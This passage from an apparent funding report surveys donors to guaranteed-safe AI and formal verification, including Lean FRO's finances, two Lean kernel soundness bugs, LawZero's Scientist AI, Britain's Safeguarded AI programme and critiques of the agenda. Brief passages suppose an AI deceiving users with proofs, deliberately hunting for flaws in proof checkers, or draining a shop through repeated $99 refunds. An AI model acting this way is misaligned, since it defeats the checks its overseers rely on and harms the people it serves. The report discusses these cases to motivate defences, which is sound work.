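Several people who fund this work also co-wrote papers arguing for it or receive money to do it. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, co-wrote both *Provably safe systems* and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, works with the Beneficial AI Foundation, and runs the MIT group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2023. Tallinn co-founded the institute and has provided most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Omohundro co-wrote both papers and can approve Speculation Grants.

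The individual programmes had similar ties. In 2015 the institute's largest grant for a research project, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist described in its annual report as "FLI's Stuart Russell". His grant was for research on human values, but he later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Daniel Dewey helped the institute run the 2015 programme and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Richard Mallah, one of four evaluators in the hardware round, had volunteered at the institute in 2015.

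Both programmes had some protection against favouritism. The institute used 16 reviewers in 2015, and Open Philanthropy followed the evaluation closely. In the hardware round, any evaluator could publicly disown a grant, and none did. But two of the four evaluators were anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they have ties to the grantees. An S-Process grant may also reflect a single evaluator's enthusiasm.

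This matters to a donor who takes other people's support as evidence. Suppose the donor starts with even odds that the agenda is worth funding, and doubles the odds for each well-informed supporter who reached that view independently. Five such supporters would raise the odds to 32 to 1. If all five were one person acting through different organizations, the odds would be only 2 to 1.

Tegmark is involved in the institute, the Beneficial AI Foundation, the MIT group and both papers, so they are not five independent supporters. They still represent more than one opinion, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has many other authors. For decisions about money, the number of independent supporters is probably closer to one than to five.

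None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. People usually fund what they believe in, and experts in a small field tend to know each other. The institute also funded Steunebrink's rival approach, and most of its 2015 grants had nothing to do with proofs, so Tegmark's views evidently did not determine its choices. But for a donor looking for a second opinion, Schmidt Sciences' grant to Atlas is more informative than another grant from Tallinn or the institute.

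## Who pays for the Lean organization, and is it AI safety funding?

The nonprofit that develops the proof assistant Lean has received at least $7.3 million in donations of known size. These donors wanted better mathematics or more reliable AI products, and none gave AI risk as a reason. Amazon talked about the safety of AI agents when it announced a gift in July 2026, but it hasn't said how much it gave. People who want guarantees about AI also use Lean, as in Stanford's small project on Lean for safe AI and the larger of the Beneficial AI Foundation's two benchmarks.

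### A nonprofit for one tool

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. By 2023 many mathematicians admired it, but it still needed much unglamorous engineering. University laboratories are poorly placed to do that work, because a doctoral student who spends a year making Lean start faster or rewriting its manual has no paper to show for it. A company could pay for it, but because Lean is free, its rivals would benefit too, and they might avoid a tool that one competitor controlled. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of Amazon's cloud division add that customers, auditors and regulators can more easily trust a proof if they can inspect the tools behind it.

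The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American science funder, had found years earlier that "usual academic structures and incentives" don't suit such tasks, according to its *Convergent Research* (2023). It helped pay instead for a focused research organization, which works on one challenge for a few years and then disbands. Such organizations hire more like start-ups than laboratories, so the plan for Lean included product, project and community managers as well as mathematicians and software engineers.

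The resulting Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, sets its milestones in public roadmaps. It recently switched from yearly to six-monthly plans because its field was changing too fast for yearly ones (Lean FRO, 2026). By February 2027 it wants to ship a code formatter and turn its prototype authoring tools into something people rely on. It will judge the tools by the number of active users and by the papers and teaching materials those users publish. Users keep asking for a debugger, but Lean FRO won't build one now because AI agents are already good at finding bugs.

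Lean FRO operates under Convergent Research, whose chief executive, Adam Marblestone, pioneered the focused research organization (FRO) model. Convergent brings founders and funders together and helps design, launch and run these organizations. It received Sloan's grant for Lean, with Marblestone as the named investigator. He also sits on Lean FRO's board. Convergent's *Get involved* reports almost $400 million from more than 30 people and institutions since 2021. Most of Convergent's fields, including biological datasets, maps of the brain's circuitry and climate research, have nothing to do with proofs.

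Jaan Tallinn was an early supporter of Convergent, Lean FRO's parent. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $389,000 grant from him for Convergent's general support. That total includes the $100,000 advance listed in the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The grant counts under none of the three labels because Lean FRO didn't exist until a year later. The charity that received it was a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, whose Schmidt Futures also gave Convergent its core funding. The Schmidts thus helped start Convergent before their other philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, paid for Atlas's specification tool.

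### How Lean checks a proof

The 100-litre water tank makes a convenient example. Suppose the level is x litres when the inlet valve opens, and it rises by a, b and c litres in the next three seconds. Counting in whole litres, an engineer could write this in Lean:

```
example (x a b c : Int) :
    x ≤ 93 → a ≤ 2 → b ≤ 2 → c ≤ 2 →
    x + a + b + c < 100 := by grind
```

`Int` means the letters stand for whole numbers, and each arrow means "if this holds, then". Everything before `:=` is the claim that a tank starting at 93 litres or less stays below 100. The last word, `grind`, calls a program that searches for a proof. Here the proof only has to show that the four limits add up to 99, which is less than 100. If the engineer changed 93 to 94, the total could reach 100, so the claim would be false and `grind` would fail.

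When `grind` succeeds, it writes out a full proof in Lean's basic logical language. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, then checks whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from `grind`, a mathematician or an AI system that may be trying to deceive its users, so people don't have to trust the source of a proof, provided the kernel is correct.

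The Lean FRO website claims that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", but in July 2026 researchers found two bugs that let someone make it accept any false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, a tool that exports proofs and re-checks them in isolation.

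The other bug was worse. Ramana Kumar, probably the researcher the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015 for work on self-modifying agents, used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. The "disproof" exploited the way the kernel handled an unusual kind of definition, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the bug worked even with Comparator. A postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them.

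Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate bug in nanoda. An honest mistake that gets past one checker will seldom get past another, because their flaws differ. A second checker protects less against a capable AI system, which could deliberately search for a flaw in each.

Lean FRO plans to include several independent kernels with Lean and a single command that re-checks a proof with all of them. Other researchers are trying to prove that the checkers are correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, so that Lean can verify statements about it. That work had already exposed one bug. In September 2026, Lean FRO released a checker that it says it has proved consistent.

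### What is known about the money

Lean FRO (2023) announced its launch on 25 July 2023 with a five-year mission and thanked Simons Foundation International, Sloan and Richard Merkin for their support. De Moura founded it with Sebastian Ullrich, who leads its engineering. De Moura (2026) said in a talk, *The State of Lean*, that it had 20 members by January 2026. The dates of the later gifts come from Lean FRO's *About* page, and the amounts come from Sloan's grant page, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* and Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*.

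| Donor | Announced | Amount | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation International | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown, probably mathematics |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1,967,868 | Mathematics |
| Richard Merkin and his foundation | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5,000,000 | AI for mathematics |
| Harmonic, an AI company | February 2026 | $300,000 | Reliable AI, and mathematics |
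| Amazon | July 2026 | Unknown | Safety of AI agents |
| XTX Markets, Gerko's trading firm | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Total of known amounts** | | **$7,267,868** | |

Lean FRO doesn't seem to publish a budget, but its size allows a rough guess. If it averaged ten people in its first two years and each cost $200,000 a year, it spent $4 million over that period. That is about twice Sloan's grant, so Simons, Merkin and any other early supporters together probably gave at least as much as Sloan. At the same rate, 20 people would cost $4 million a year. Gerko's gift would cover about 15 months of that, but it isn't for general costs. In another January talk, de Moura described it as paying for a three-year programme to make Lean easier to use.

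Amazon's gift is the largest single donation in Lean FRO's history, so it presumably exceeds Gerko's $5 million. If it does, the organization has raised more than $12 million even without the other unknown amounts. Amazon presumably also pays much or all of de Moura's salary, since he is a senior scientist at its cloud division while he leads the technical work at Lean FRO. Lean FRO lists him as one of three board members, with Marblestone and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University. There is no sign that Amazon steers Lean to its own advantage. But Amazon argues that people can trust Lean because it is independent, and that argument gets harder to defend as Amazon's share of the costs grows.

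According to de Moura, the organization must support itself by August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation. The Lean FRO's second-year roadmap names the Rust and Linux foundations as models. Companies that depend on Rust and Linux provide much of those foundations' funding, and Lean already seems to be moving toward corporate funding. Its three launch donors were philanthropists, while all three gifts announced in 2026 came from companies.

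### What the donors wanted

Sloan's grant was meant to make mathematics "more reliable, searchable, understandable, and accessible". The grant page says that even famous mathematicians are sometimes unsure whether their own long proofs are right, but it doesn't mention dangers from AI.

There is less evidence of why Simons and Merkin gave. The Simons Foundation, which is closely related to Simons Foundation International, has an article on Lean's impact on mathematics in its *Annual Report 2025 Edition* (2026). The article suggests why Simons gave, but it was published three years later and isn't a statement of reasons. Merkin supported an organization that introduced itself as dedicated to "the Formal Mathematics revolution", so he at least knew he was funding mathematics.

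Gerko wanted to advance the use of AI in mathematical research. Renaissance Philanthropy says his gift to Lean FRO should let people work with Lean in more natural language and connect formal proofs with the informal proofs mathematicians write. It hopes the results will also provide data and infrastructure for AI tools that discover theorems and help solve problems in science, engineering and finance. This would make AI systems more capable, but whether they also became safer would depend on how people used them.

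Harmonic's interest in Lean is closely tied to its product, an AI model called Aristotle that uses Lean to check its answers. The company says this eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Harmonic also wants more students, developers and teachers to have access to Lean.

Amazon's reasons are the closest to the argument for guaranteed-safe AI. In the company's announcement, Cook and Bice say that AI agents increasingly move money, approve claims and run critical infrastructure, and that testing isn't enough because it covers only the cases someone thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues made much the same argument in 2024. ITPro's *Amazon targets agent safety gains with investment in team behind Lean* also describes the gift as an attempt to make agents safer. But Amazon is mainly concerned with whether its customers can trust an agent with business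 tasks, not with the catastrophes that worry most donors in this field. Cook and Bice also credit Lean with a pivotal part in teaching AI systems to reason.

### Mathlib and the AI for Math Fund

Gerko gave another $5 million to Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, which volunteers have built up to more than a million lines. The money set up the Mathlib Initiative, which is hosted by Renaissance Philanthropy and officially launched in September 2025. The initiative is meant to broaden and deepen the library and add definitions useful for programming.

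Even the purely mathematical parts could help guaranteed-safe AI. Proving that a driverless car will stop in time requires calculus, and proving a limit on the probability of a failure requires probability theory. Mathlib contains a good deal of both, so engineers don't have to start from nothing. Amazon already uses Lean proofs about randomness in SampCert, a library that protects privacy in shared datasets by adding carefully chosen noise.

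The totals include gifts to both Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative under tools, which brings the known amount to $12,267,868. Counting the Mathlib gifts as tools is generous, because most of that money will probably pay for mathematics that isn't needed to verify software.

The AI for Math Fund is harder to classify. Renaissance Philanthropy runs it, and XTX Markets was its founding donor. In January 2026, de Moura put the fund at $18 million and said that 14 of its projects featured Lean. Teaching AI to prove properties of programs would be relevant here, but teaching it to prove theorems about prime numbers would help only indirectly. The fund exists to advance mathematics, and using Lean doesn't by itself make a project about software, so the totals exclude the $18 million.

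CSLib, the computer science library to which an Atlas researcher contributes, is more directly connected to verified software, and companies already play a large part in it. De Moura names six people behind it, including himself. Five of them work for Amazon or Google DeepMind, and two of those five also hold university posts.

### Safer AI or more capable AI?

Lean's most direct use for AI safety would be to prove properties of AI systems themselves. TorchLean, which came out in May 2026, connects Lean with PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks. It could help them state and prove properties of a network, though useful results about a large language model are probably far off. More often, people use Lean to verify ordinary software that AI systems might attack. Microsoft, for example, uses it to verify encryption code in its products.

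Lean FRO is also testing the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. In a project called Hex, its staff write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs. Lean FRO says the programs already compete with the best unverified software. Algebra suits this method unusually well because everyone agrees on what the product of two polynomials should be.

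It is much harder to agree on what an AI agent should do. Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $100. Lean could verify that the software around the agent blocks every larger refund. The agent could still pay a fraudster $99 a thousand times, costing the shop $99,000 without breaking the rule. In Computer Weekly, Cook describes this kind of failure, in which an agent is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended". He says formal verification eliminates the risk, but it can do so only if someone has also written down what the designers wanted to prevent, such as more than $100 in refunds to one customer in a month.

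A proof about a model of a program may also not hold for the program itself. Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, their language for specifying who may do what. Then they run the model and the actual program on many of the same inputs and compare the outputs. This testing makes mistakes in the program less likely but doesn't prove that there are none.

Lean can't check assumptions about the physical world either. In the tank example, the proof depends on the engineer's limit of 2 litres a second.

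AI companies use Lean to train models to prove theorems. A model attempts a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This can continue for millions of theorems without a person checking the answers. Google DeepMind used this method to build AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof also relied on Lean's built-in proof methods. De Moura argued for improving those methods by telling his audience, "By developing better moves/tactics, we enable even more powerful AI." A donor who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly could object to paying for those improvements for the same reason.

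It isn't clear how much Lean contributes to the companies' progress. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad using ordinary written arguments, without Lean, while Harmonic reached it with Lean. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models may still have benefited from earlier training on Lean proofs, and Amazon calls generating such proofs a key method for reducing models' errors. By September 2026, Lean FRO was listing Anthropic's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a new result about prime numbers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had helped to establish. In both cases Lean supplied the evidence that the proofs were right. That evidence is useful to everyone, but it also makes AI systems that are good at mathematics more valuable to the companies that own them.

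How much a gift serves AI safety depends partly on what it pays for. Faster, more powerful proof automation helps AI companies at least as much as safety researchers, and the companies can afford to fund it themselves, as Amazon now does. Stronger defences against false proofs are essential for anyone who plans to accept a safety proof from an AI system they don't trust, while mathematicians who trust their colleagues seldom need them.

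## How much money is this beside public and private investment?

Since 2023, private donors have awarded about $1.9 million to guaranteed-safe AI and about $14.2 million to the tools it relies on. One British government programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million (about $79 million at $1.34 to the pound). The private total would be much larger if it included work on safer AI more broadly, because one such nonprofit, LawZero, has raised more than $35 million.

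### Adding up the grants

The count starts in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro published *Provably safe systems* and both Atlas Computing and the Lean organization began work. It excludes matching pledges and prizes, which donors pay only if a condition is met. To avoid double counting, it uses Atlas's own ledger for Atlas's income before the 2026 award. That ledger probably includes the $800,000 in Speculation Grants.

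| Label | Grants | Amount | State of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Atlas Computing, unrestricted gifts | $1,680,077 | Received |
| Core | Tegmark's group at MIT | $223,000 | Recommended |
| Core | Stanford, Lean Verification for Safe AI | $35,000 | Recommended |
| **Core** | **Total** | **$1,938,077** | |
| Tools | Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative | $12,267,868 | Announced |
| Tools | Topos Institute | $1,111,000 | Recommended |
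| Tools | James Payor | $409,000 | Recommended |
| Tools | Schmidt Sciences and Amazon to Atlas | $375,000 | Received |
| **Tools** | **Total** | **$14,162,868** | |
| Adjacent | 2024 hardware round | $4,099,000 | Recommended |
| Adjacent | Atlas Computing, 2026 award | $2,776,000 | Recommended |
| Adjacent | Trustless TEE | $1,174,000 | Recommended |
| Adjacent | Initiative Committee, hardware prototypes | $900,000 | Recommended |
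| Adjacent | TamperSec, 2026 award | $598,000 | Recommended |
| Adjacent | Ulyssean | $524,000 | Recommended |
| Adjacent | Jesse Han to Atlas | $15,000 | Received |
| Adjacent | LawZero | over $35,000,000 | Raised, by its own account |
| **Adjacent** | **Total** | **over $45,086,000** | |

Atlas's core figure is its ledger total of $2,070,077 minus three gifts. Schmidt Sciences' $300,000 and probably Amazon's $75,000 paid for tools, and Jesse Han's $15,000 came after Atlas changed its plans. The ledger gives a date only for each donor's first gift, so some of the remaining money may also have come after the change.

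The ledger records money received, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, which accounts for $11.8 million of the table, records recommendations, which can differ from the amounts paid. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to reduce long-term risks, publishes both figures. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund recommended $6,290,550 over those eleven months and paid out $5,363,105, or 15 percent less.

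Including conditional money would add $40,000 to the core category, $438,000 to the tools category and at least $5 million to the adjacent category. The adjacent amount is Tallinn's prize for inspections between AI companies.

Counting Atlas's 2026 award as core would more than double the core total, to $4.7 million. Oath Technologies' $2,975,000 is in none of the totals because its purpose is unclear, but it is larger than the whole core total. Open Philanthropy's $100,000 for Atlas may already be on the ledger. If it isn't, adding it would raise the core total to just over $2 million.

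The total for tools is certainly too low, because it omits gifts of unknown size to Lean FRO. If Amazon alone gave more than $5 million, as seems likely, the total is more than $19 million. Most of that money would still be for mathematics or reliable business software.

### Smaller donors

The Long-Term Future Fund made 141 grants in those eleven months, averaging $38,000. Zhang and colleagues describe grants for experiments on how models follow instructions, interpretability research, videos about AI risk and a study of biological security, among other things, but none for verification. They warn that these examples are unrepresentative, and thirteen grantees, who received $529,819, asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports.

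A formal verification project could presumably have won a grant with one strong supporter among the fund's managers. The fund tends to support a project when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral. It gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the field, although two managers who had looked closely at the project weren't convinced it was good enough.

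Schmidt Sciences appears more often than any other donor outside Tallinn and Tegmark's circle. It pays for Atlas's specification tool and is one of several backers of LawZero and the Alignment Project, a British fund described below. The announcements for those two don't give its share, so $300,000 is its only gift of known size in the totals.

Some small funders also depend on the large ones. The Long-Term Future Fund received $692,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023, and Open Philanthropy matched other people's donations to it two to one. Manifund, a website where donors finance small projects directly, received $90,000 from Tallinn in 2024. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, has been awarded $1,046,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2024. A grant from one of these organizations may therefore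 be money that Tallinn gave it, and adding the grant to his own gifts would count that money twice.

The totals include no money from Manifund, the Foresight Institute's own grants, ACX Grants (run by the blogger Scott Alexander), or sponsors of the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars. Adding grants from those sources could change the core total substantially, since about twenty awards of $100,000 would double it, but could hardly change the comparison with public money.

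### LawZero and Safe AI for Humanity

Tallinn's largest gift for a mathematically ambitious approach to safe AI went to Mila, the Quebec institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In 2024 the Initiative Committee recommended $4 million for Safe AI for Humanity, his project at Mila. That was nearly a quarter of what the committee gave that year and ten times what it gave Topos.

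Bengio launched LawZero, which Mila had incubated, in June 2025. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size brought the total to more than $35 million in August. That total may already include the earlier $4 million grant for Mila, which the table leaves out. If the Mila grant is separate, the adjacent total is about $49 million.

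In a press release, LawZero (2026) also lists NVIDIA, the chip company, as a donor and reports that Tallinn gave through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tallinn could therefore also be the source of the foundation's $360,000 on Atlas's ledger, though many other donors use the foundation.

LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, has some of the parts of a guaranteed-safe design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a predictor that learns to estimate how likely events are, using the hypotheses that best explain its data. The predictor learns to distinguish what someone claimed from what is true, so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, so it should have no incentive to steer people. Separate, auditable code handles actions such as searching, and a guardrail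 withholds any answer it judges too risky.

The predictor thus serves as the world model, and the guardrail as the verifier. For the 100-litre water tank, the shield blocks the valve above 93 litres because of a calculation that covers every flow the model allows, and an engineer can check that calculation. With Scientist AI, the engineer might instead ask how likely the tank is to overflow and get the answer "one in ten thousand". That estimate could allow for a rise in mains pressure that nobody had written into a model, which the shield can't do. But the engineer would have no proof to check and would have to rely on the predictor being accurate and honest.

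LawZero argues mathematically that serious harm would require the predictor to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and that nothing in its training pushes it to do so. It concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. This is a quantitative safety case, but it doesn't prove a limit on the harm from a particular action, so this report counts LawZero as adjacent. Counting it as core would bring the core total to about $37 million, nearly all of it for one organization.

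Open Philanthropy has also supported LawZero, whose design has a mathematical safety case, so its $100,000 grant to Atlas doesn't show the full extent of its interest in this kind of work. LawZero's design is built around machine learning, though, which Open Philanthropy's staff know well. The amount it gave LawZero is unknown.

In September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (somewhat more than US$200 million). The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada.

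If all the government funding arrives, it will make up about six of every seven dollars LawZero has raised. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. That insulation will now be harder to keep, because Canadian and German ministers justified the funding partly by national control over technology.

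### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The £59 million for Safeguarded AI comes from the research agency ARIA, and David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It first aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification before they take effect.

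| Original area | Original plan | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continues as "Tooling", with more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit to develop the AI that the gatekeeper needs | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Continues, starting with cybersecurity |

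The cancelled area would have created a sizeable new organization. ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, and the winner would have received the £18 million.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop, and that he would more likely than not choose no winner. When he told colleagues this shortly before the deadline, ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA ended the competition.

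ARIA next changed the applications area. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, it dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems but let the first group finish. ARIA had originally assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, in which case a gatekeeper would have been a safer way to offer access to it. Developers released such models anyway, so demonstrating a gatekeeper could prevent less.

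Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million into tooling. It gives as a second reason for the change that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

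ARIA describes the handover as the next step after Dalrymple laid the technical foundations. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he has also lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 percent and taken up a different route to aligned AI. ARIA doesn't link the handover to this change in his views.

Some of the money for tooling funds abstract research, such as how to prove something about a machine that a neural network controls when nobody can follow the network's reasoning. Ammann's plan includes *neural certificates*, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a heater might move a room's temperature halfway towards 20 degrees every minute. The distance from 20 halves each time, which proves that the temperature can never drift away, without checking every starting temperature. That distance is the certificate.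 For a power grid, no one can find a suitable quantity by hand, so researchers train a second network to supply one, and a checker confirms that the quantity always falls.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, most of them at British universities. Some grantees also have private support. Topos Research UK, the British counterpart of the Topos Institute, leads one project. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, which hosts another, has had $83,000 in outright grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2023. Tallinn's money supplements much larger public funding for this kind of work.

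ARIA's funding for applications now goes to software. ARIA wants teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. ARIA says teams can apply on a rolling basis. The work is modelled on an American military programme in which verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew.

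Under the labels used for private grants, the programme would have moved from "core" towards "tools", because verifying a firewall, like verifying Signal, gives no assurance about an AI system. The theory projects still cover limits on the probability of harm, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the cancelled machine-learning area would have built an AI system to work inside the guarantee, and no private donor in the table has paid for that work either.

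### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's funds at £27 million, or about $36 million. Its backers include governments, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and charities such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. ARIA is also a backer, so its share could also be counted in other public totals.

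The largest contribution of known size is OpenAI's £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for supporting outside research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. That argument fits guaranteed-safe AI well. But OpenAI has no say in which projects get funded, so its gift isn't an endorsement of any of them.

The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. It describes three of the 60. LawZero won an award for Scientist AI, economists at Yale and MIT will study the rules and incentives around AI systems, and a Stanford group will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. None of the three involves a proof that a system meets a written specification. LawZero's project includes a "verifier", but this is an AI component that checks another component's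 hypotheses in ordinary language.

That leaves 57 awards. Some may well concern verification, since the fund covers complexity theory and cryptography, where researchers write proofs. Even one such award could be significant, because awards usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and £1 million is about 70 percent of the private core total.

### What the difference in scale does

The field's donors have made much larger grants to other AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $22,732,096 in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That one grant exceeds all known core and tools funding since 2023. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit secured that sum in one year, from backers that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing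 Fund. So a general shortage of safety money can't explain why core work has received so little.

Commercial investment is larger still. Venture investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into start-ups that train AI to write machine-checked proofs, including Harmonic, the Lean FRO donor. They expect these companies to sell products such as reliable software or mathematical reasoning. It's hard to see who would buy a formal definition of harm, so this money is unlikely to replace donations for the work listed under core.

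The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, much of it for AI. Even at a deliberately low $100 billion a year, they would spend as much as the private core total in about ten minutes, and as much as the core and tools totals together in under an hour and a half.

At $200,000 a year per person, the rough figure used earlier for Lean FRO's staff, the core total pays for less than ten years of one person's work. Stanford's $35,000 covers about two months. Many researchers accept less than $200,000 a year. The Long-Term Future Fund paid one alignment researcher, Logan Smith, $40,000 every six months for two years. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for a stipend of $71,000, which Zhang and colleagues say was substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere.

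People on such terms can easily leave. Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in studying the inner workings of language models. They may have continued their work there with better equipment, so the donors' money wasn't necessarily wasted. But if a small research agenda loses two or three specialists, there may be nobody to replace them. Companies already employ much of the relevant talent, including most of the people behind CSLib.

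The grants fall even further short of the cost of computing. Open Philanthropy's grant for one Berkeley laboratory's computing power is a third larger than the core total. LawZero needs dedicated machines to do its research at scale, and turned to governments for the next stage. ARIA had £18 million for machine learning and still concluded that companies would reach the goal first.

Donors gain something from the companies' spending because they can rent the resulting models. Better models make proofs cheaper for a small nonprofit as well as for Amazon. They help less with specifications, because people still have to decide what a system must never do.

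## Is the agenda a good use of a donor's money?

Funding specification tools is now easier to justify than funding the full guaranteed-safe agenda. AI agents have become good at writing proofs, and companies pay for that progress. Nobody has shown how to model the world or define harm outside fairly narrow engineering problems, which are the parts of the agenda its critics doubted most.

Most of the objections come from two critics. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made his in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson wrote an essay called *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and could have been a co-author. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote that paper and now directs Safeguarded AI, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the agenda deserves serious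 investment but doesn't claim that it is sure to succeed.

### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers proved that the onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a defective transistor might stop the computer. He expects guarantees about AI to apply, at best, to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

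Ammann replies that a model can leave out a lot as long as everything it includes is true. Engineers may be able to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without being able to predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, they don't need complete data about the starting conditions.

Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks that could be enough. Suppose a learning program drives a car, and a simple backup program can stop the car. A verifier only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still stop the car safely, not prove that the learning program will drive safely all day. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately.

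The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann would check only whether the virus can enter a human cell, by modelling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, a loss she accepts. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the check would need a reliable prediction from chemistry for each of 30,000 pairs. Hatfield-Dodds says proposals of this sort would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

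In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro responds to the talk with a more modest plan for DNA synthesisers. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. That looks feasible, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

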